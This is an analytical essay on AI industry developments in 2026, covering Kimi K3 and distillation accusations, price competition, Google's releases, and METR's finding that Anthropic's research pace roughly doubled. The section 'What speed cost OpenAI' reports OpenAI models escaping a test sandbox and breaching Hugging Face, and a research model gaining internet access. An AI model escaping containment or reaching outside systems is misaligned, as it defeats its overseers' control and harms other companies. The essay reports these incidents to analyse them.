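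K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 for input and $15 for output, the same as the standard price Anthropic was then planning for Sonnet 5. The output price was almost four times the $4 Moonshot charged for its previous model. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* treated this as the end of super-cheap Chinese AI. K3's cost per task was close to Sol's. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2, so few customers could run it on their own machines. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

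K3's main advantage over Sol was control. Moonshot released the weights as promised, with few restrictions on use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides. That control must have looked more valuable in July than in May, since Fable 5 had just been unavailable for 18 days.

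### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He was accusing Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's answers. Kratsios defended what he called legitimate distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, and condemned only covert copying on an industrial scale. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" in such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

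The dates make the strongest form of the accusation hard to accept. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which was available on only about 19 of those days. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told DeepLearning.AI that this was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

Hancock's objection is convincing for most of K3's training, which must have begun well before 9 June. It is weaker for the last stage, when developers adjust a nearly finished model using far fewer examples. Moonshot could perhaps have used some Fable 5 answers at that stage. That would fit what Kratsios said, but it would not explain most of what K3 can do. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which had been available for much longer, though Kratsios named Fable.

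Anthropic may be able to settle the question by checking its stored Fable 5 traffic and the alerts from its distillation classifier for signs that anyone had been collecting answers in bulk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious than the government. He said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's models.

The Commerce Ministry, rather than Moonshot, gave the fullest Chinese response. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence". Like Hancock, it pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET pointed out that the ministry was denying the practice while arguing that everybody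 did it. The two positions are consistent if the ministry meant only that Moonshot had not copied Fable 5, but the statement does not prove that.

### Are open-weight models good enough for real projects?

Reuters asked Dianne Penn about K3 on the day Opus 5 came out. She said it "remains to be seen" how open-weight models generally perform on the complicated real-world projects that people give Claude. She did not discuss the accusation in the published remarks.

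Some evidence already existed, and it favoured K3. On AA-Briefcase, the private test of long office projects, K3 had scored 1547, behind Fable 5's 1583 but ahead of Sol's 1495. Moonshot had never seen the questions and so could not have trained K3 on them, which makes this result harder to dismiss than a score on a public test. K3 also ranked first on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench.

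Other evidence supported Penn. When K3 didn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. Moonshot itself admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

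The best later evidence came on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46.

This jump came from a change of tests, not from open-weight developers suddenly falling behind. It suggests that the old index understated how far behind they already were. One possible reason is that they train more heavily towards public tests, as some critics of K3 alleged. But the new tests were also harder, and hard tests separate strong models better even if no developer has trained for them. Either way, Penn's doubt is fairly well supported for the most difficult work.

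It also applies to Anthropic's own models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index.

### Did rivals react to Anthropic?

OpenAI measured its own models against Fable 5. When it released GPT-5.6, it advertised that Sol had beaten Fable 5 by 13.1 points on Agents' Last Exam, a claim Willison (2026) quoted that day in *GPT-5.6*. Interruptions by Fable 5's classifiers may explain part of the margin. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) opened with another comparison to Fable 5, on coding and cost.

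OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 17 days after Fable 5's launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the system, so it must have been preparing the release before or around the time Fable 5 appeared. The US government then asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and the public got access on 9 July. If Anthropic affected the public release date, it was probably through the shutdown, which had made officials more cautious about new models. The government also let trusted partners return to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

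Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that Moonshot launched K3 just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference is enough to explain the date. Google had wanted to release its flagship in June but was not satisfied with it. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Shao, it discarded several candidates because they hardly improved on Flash. Google had also been putting more people and computing power into coding since the start of the year, and by April its co-founder Sergey Brin was personally involved in a team working on it. Google was worried about falling behind on coding and agents months before any Claude 5 model existed.

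Google sped up later, announcing a plan in July for new models or updates almost every month. Aragon Research's analysis *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* plausibly interprets the plan as a response to the release cycles of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The price changes are more suggestive:

| Date | Change | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% to $0.20 and $1.20, and Terra by 20% to $2 and $12 | Opus 5, six days earlier, or cheap open-weight models |
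| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's lower price permanent | OpenAI's cuts, 11 days earlier |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 | Opus 5, four weeks earlier |
| Early September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 | Fable 5, at the same price |

OpenAI's July price cut for Luna looks much more like competition with open-weight models than a response to Opus 5. OpenAI left the price of Sol, the model that competed with Opus 5, unchanged. The 80% cut would lower Luna's cost per task from 21 cents to about four, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's in June, and Luna scored seven points higher than V4 Pro.

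OpenAI gave efficiency as its reason for cutting prices. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) says that Sol helped rewrite the software that runs the models, which cut serving costs by 20%, and that Sol also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together, those gains would justify a price cut of about 30%. OpenAI also mentions years of other improvements, but it probably also accepted a lower profit on Luna or had been charging much more than the model cost to run.

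OpenAI's discount on Sol is the move most likely to have been a reaction to Opus 5. Before the discount, Sol's output cost $5 more per million tokens than Opus 5's; afterwards, it cost $5 less. The prices come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. But the only evidence of a reaction is the timing, and the same is true of Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 5. Astra's price was exactly the same as Fable 5's, probably on purpose, but this shows at most that OpenAI knew what customers were already paying for a top model.

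### What speed cost OpenAI

In July, OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. Axios mentioned the incident in its report on Opus 5. It is a more serious failure than the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market. In the jailbreak, Amazon's researchers persuaded a model to help them, whereas OpenAI's models got into another company's systems during OpenAI's own tests.

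OpenAI then paused some of its training twice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was stopping some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company later halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet altogether.

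It is unclear whether haste caused any of this. A model can escape from a badly built sandbox even if its developer works slowly. But a company that trains new models quickly has less time to check each environment, and stopping puts it at a disadvantage when competitors carry on.

The pauses did not stop OpenAI from selling new models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published during the second pause, compares Google's model with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had just replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. OpenAI had evidently finished both Sol models before it stopped work. Anthropic had the opposite problem in June, when customers couldn't use its finished model but it could still work on the next one. Any delay would have shown up in later OpenAI models, and it can't have been very long, because GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November.

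### Google's return in the autumn

In early September, Google ranked seventh among developers on the index, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and the two leaders, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, mocked Google on X, writing "gemini who?". An earlier article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, said Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero".

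Google then released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. The first, Gemini 4 Argon, came out on 30 September and was available only to selected users. It scored 53 points, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 more than Google's previous flagship. Access to the next flagship was also limited when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at the top of the index on 28 October, less than two months after Google had ranked seventh.

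Its lead lasted less than three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place and GPT-6.2 Astra in second by 17 November. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, this time to the public. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third with 61 points, one more than Carbon. As with Anthropic's four summer releases, the number of releases overstates the progress. Argon and Carbon were large steps, but Neon was mostly a cheaper and faster version of Carbon.

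That order still held in early December, but the margins were small and other tests produced different rankings. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a SemiAnalysis benchmark covering fields such as chip design, finance and biology, although the model did badly at software engineering. The paper called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive".

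Price remained the easiest way to compete with Anthropic. As a coding agent, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, while Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of its cost per task.

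## How fast Anthropic was moving, and whether the pace lasted

On the day Opus 5 came out, Dianne Penn told Reuters that the release reflected a rapid pace of development. That wording is Reuters's paraphrase, and the story, as The News International published it, gives no measure of speed. Penn also said that Anthropic was continuing to deliver frontier intelligence and to "bring that as accessibly as possible with every model generation", which is about getting strong models to more people.

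Anthropic released models about twice as often that summer as in the previous six months. But on its own index, its best model in July was not measurably more capable than its best in June. Evidence that came out in the autumn suggests Anthropic's research was nevertheless speeding up, in a way the release dates did not show.

### Three upgrades in 45 days

Sonnet 5 came out 21 days after Fable 5, and Opus 5 came out 24 days after Sonnet 5. Including the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the average gap was 19 days, down from an average of 37 days between releases from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8. But these averages are based on only three and five gaps, respectively, and two of the earlier gaps (9 and 12 days) were shorter than both gaps after Fable 5.

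The summer looks less unusual when each tier is counted separately.

| Upgrade | Days between releases |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 57 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 133 |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 63 |

Opus customers waited longer for Opus 5 than they had for Opus 4.8, and Sonnet customers waited more than four months. The releases came so close together because upgrades to three tiers fell within the same 45 days. Anthropic chooses when to change the generation number, so the shared 5 doesn't mean the models came from a single burst of progress. Anthropic kept the number 4 for more than a year after launching the Claude 4 generation in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025), even though the models improved a great deal in that time.

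The four names also stand for only three underlying models, and only the one behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 advanced Anthropic's capability frontier.

### What the capability index showed

Anthropic tracks overall capability with the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The index uses the pattern of scores across many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale.

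| Model | AECI score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 |

The scores that Anthropic reported differ by 0.8 points, while each interval is more than eight points wide, so the index doesn't show which model is more capable. On Epoch AI's own index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 the following September, a rise of a little over a point a month. If the AECI has a similar scale, even a real difference of 0.8 points would be less than a month's progress at that rate.

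In July, Anthropic offered similar measured capability at half of Fable 5's price per token and a fifth of Mythos Preview's price in April. The saving on a finished task was often smaller, and list prices include a profit margin that Anthropic can change. Still, it is real progress when a cheaper model can do what only a more expensive one could do about six weeks earlier. The AECI doesn't account for price, so it doesn't measure this kind of progress. Penn's actual words, which were about accessibility, describe July better than the paraphrase about pace.

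### Why the releases came so close together

The simplest explanation for the frequent releases is that Anthropic had more products to upgrade. Axios described AI companies as dividing their line-ups into different combinations of intelligence, cost and speed. Anthropic had three tiers until April, when the Mythos class added a fourth. A company with four tiers will release models more often even if its research is no faster.

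Commercial pressure probably mattered too. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just before the June launch, and it was competing with OpenAI for business customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took Anthropic to be telling investors in its October prospectus that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. This all shows a motive for speed, but the best direct evidence of hurry is Anthropic's admission that it put off making Fable 5's classifiers more precise in order to launch sooner. That admission concerns the launch date, not the speed of the research.

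More computing power is a less convincing explanation for the summer's pace. In June, Anthropic was too short of it to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions, and the largest purchases came later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third to short-term computing contracts. Anthropic had also committed to $895.4 billion of future computing. That might help explain later models, but most of it can't have helped train the ones released in June and July.

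The remaining explanation is that AI was helping Anthropic to build AI. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output may not have grown as much, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the organisation that had tested Mythos 5, estimated the effect on research output. Under every standard economic model that Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output.

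The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI models can easily write long code. Kwa also presented the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it. Doubling researchers' output would not make the models improve twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power.

### The threshold for AI-driven research

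Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes the same distinction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. Either it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI speeds up its work so much that its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two.

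A doubling counts only under certain conditions:

- Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended pace that it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and not just extra staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

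Anthropic does not have to wait until it has measured the doubling. The threshold also applies if the company expects one.

In July, Anthropic said that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace. Opus 5 did little to change that view, since the model had not measurably moved the AECI and did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave a fuller account. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that early indicators suggested the speed-up was less than twofold. It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI.

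### METR's criticism of the August report

METR read both the public report and a private version, and thought the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor of just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

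No one can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally correct, but it made a figure almost equal to 2 sound clearly below it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nine days before Opus 5 came out, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. Anthropic's July statement was therefore defensible, but much less certain than it sounded.

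METR had warned of this kind of problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the report's conclusion about automated research, though METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly for what followed, METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it, and that Anthropic had not considered this possibility in the report.

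### METR's estimate that the pace had doubled

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing data and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that in October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

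The estimated pace varies considerably with the method. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Way of estimating | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
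| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 suggests that part of the increase was Anthropic catching up. METR noted that Anthropic had improved relatively slowly before, which makes its recent progress look faster. But the baseline was not slow by historical standards. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up by 90% in April 2024, about when reasoning models began to appear, and nearly all of METR's comparison period falls after that change.

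METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. On the simplest reading of METR's estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but that finding does not show how much Anthropic gained from using more computing power for experiments. METR also believed other factors had contributed to the gains of late 2025.

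Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. The benchmarks are also limited because they mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and developers may have trained too closely towards them. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

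I would still give the central finding a good deal of weight.

 

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the team was not trying to confirm its own forecast. Estimates of the speed-up had also been rising for weeks. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Opus 5.5, released in late September, and about 1.7 times from the card for a new Haiku model.

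Mowshowitz also explains that the faster trend became clear only once METR included models that Anthropic was using internally and had not released. Someone who looked only at public models, including the summer's releases, could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers.

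Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Finding better methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises that estimate to about ten times, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

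In informal polls, some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 times, which seems to match Cotra's figure, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered them without much thought. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters more, a smaller boost would be enough. The claim that researchers must have sped up by more than the models did is more reliable than the figure itself.

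### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Anthropic changed its position across three versions of its stock-market prospectus, which Zinner compared. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

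A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers where the company expects its research to go. Outsiders can't assess the forecast because Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from describing the forecasts METR had seen.

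This makes Anthropic's July statement look like a poor guide to what was coming. It does not prove the statement wrong, because Anthropic was describing what it had observed. Anthropic's admission that it had previously missed an acceleration is a good reason to act on forecasts, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research has been done.

The measures Anthropic plans at this threshold mostly concern control rather than speed. It intends to record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans stronger security, more systematic alignment tests and better internal searches for jailbreaks. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

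### Google's accounts of its own pace

Google's experience suggests that heavy use of AI does not automatically speed up progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

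Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google may have changed its view as newer models arrived, or Kavukcuoglu may have used looser wording than the October report. AI can also be a major factor in gains without making them come faster than before, for example if it makes up for new ideas getting harder to find.

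### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's next release after Opus 5 was Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 39 days later on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presented the launch as an answer to customers' complaints as much as an advance in intelligence. Anthropic kept token prices the same but cut the charge for reusing stored input by 75%, which matters most for long-running agents. It also offered businesses new privacy protections. METR had API access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before the launch (METR, 2026).

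Opus 5.5 followed in late September. By early December, Anthropic had also released Sonnet 5.5, a new Haiku, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. If each Mythos and Fable pair again shares one model, Anthropic released at least five new underlying models in the 19 weeks after Opus 5, or about one every four weeks. That pace was a little slower than in the summer but faster than before the summer.

Anthropic upgraded its strongest model at steadier intervals. Mythos 5 came 63 days after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 came 84 days after that, and the system card for Mythos 5.2 is dated 69 days later. These intervals show no acceleration. If METR is right that progress had roughly doubled, the models must have been improving more with each release, or improving inside the company before customers saw them.

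### Proposals to limit the pace

By autumn, the companies developing AI fastest were also calling for limits on the pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. The first concern he named was AI's growing role in building its successors. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants any limits on pace to apply to everyone.

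On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal. They suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model has low perplexity if it gives a high probability to the words that come next.

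Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes a model capable, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

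A limit on capability would at least restrict the right thing. In the summer of 2026, it might have held back the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it probably would not have stopped Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. A limit on the number of releases would have applied to all of them equally.
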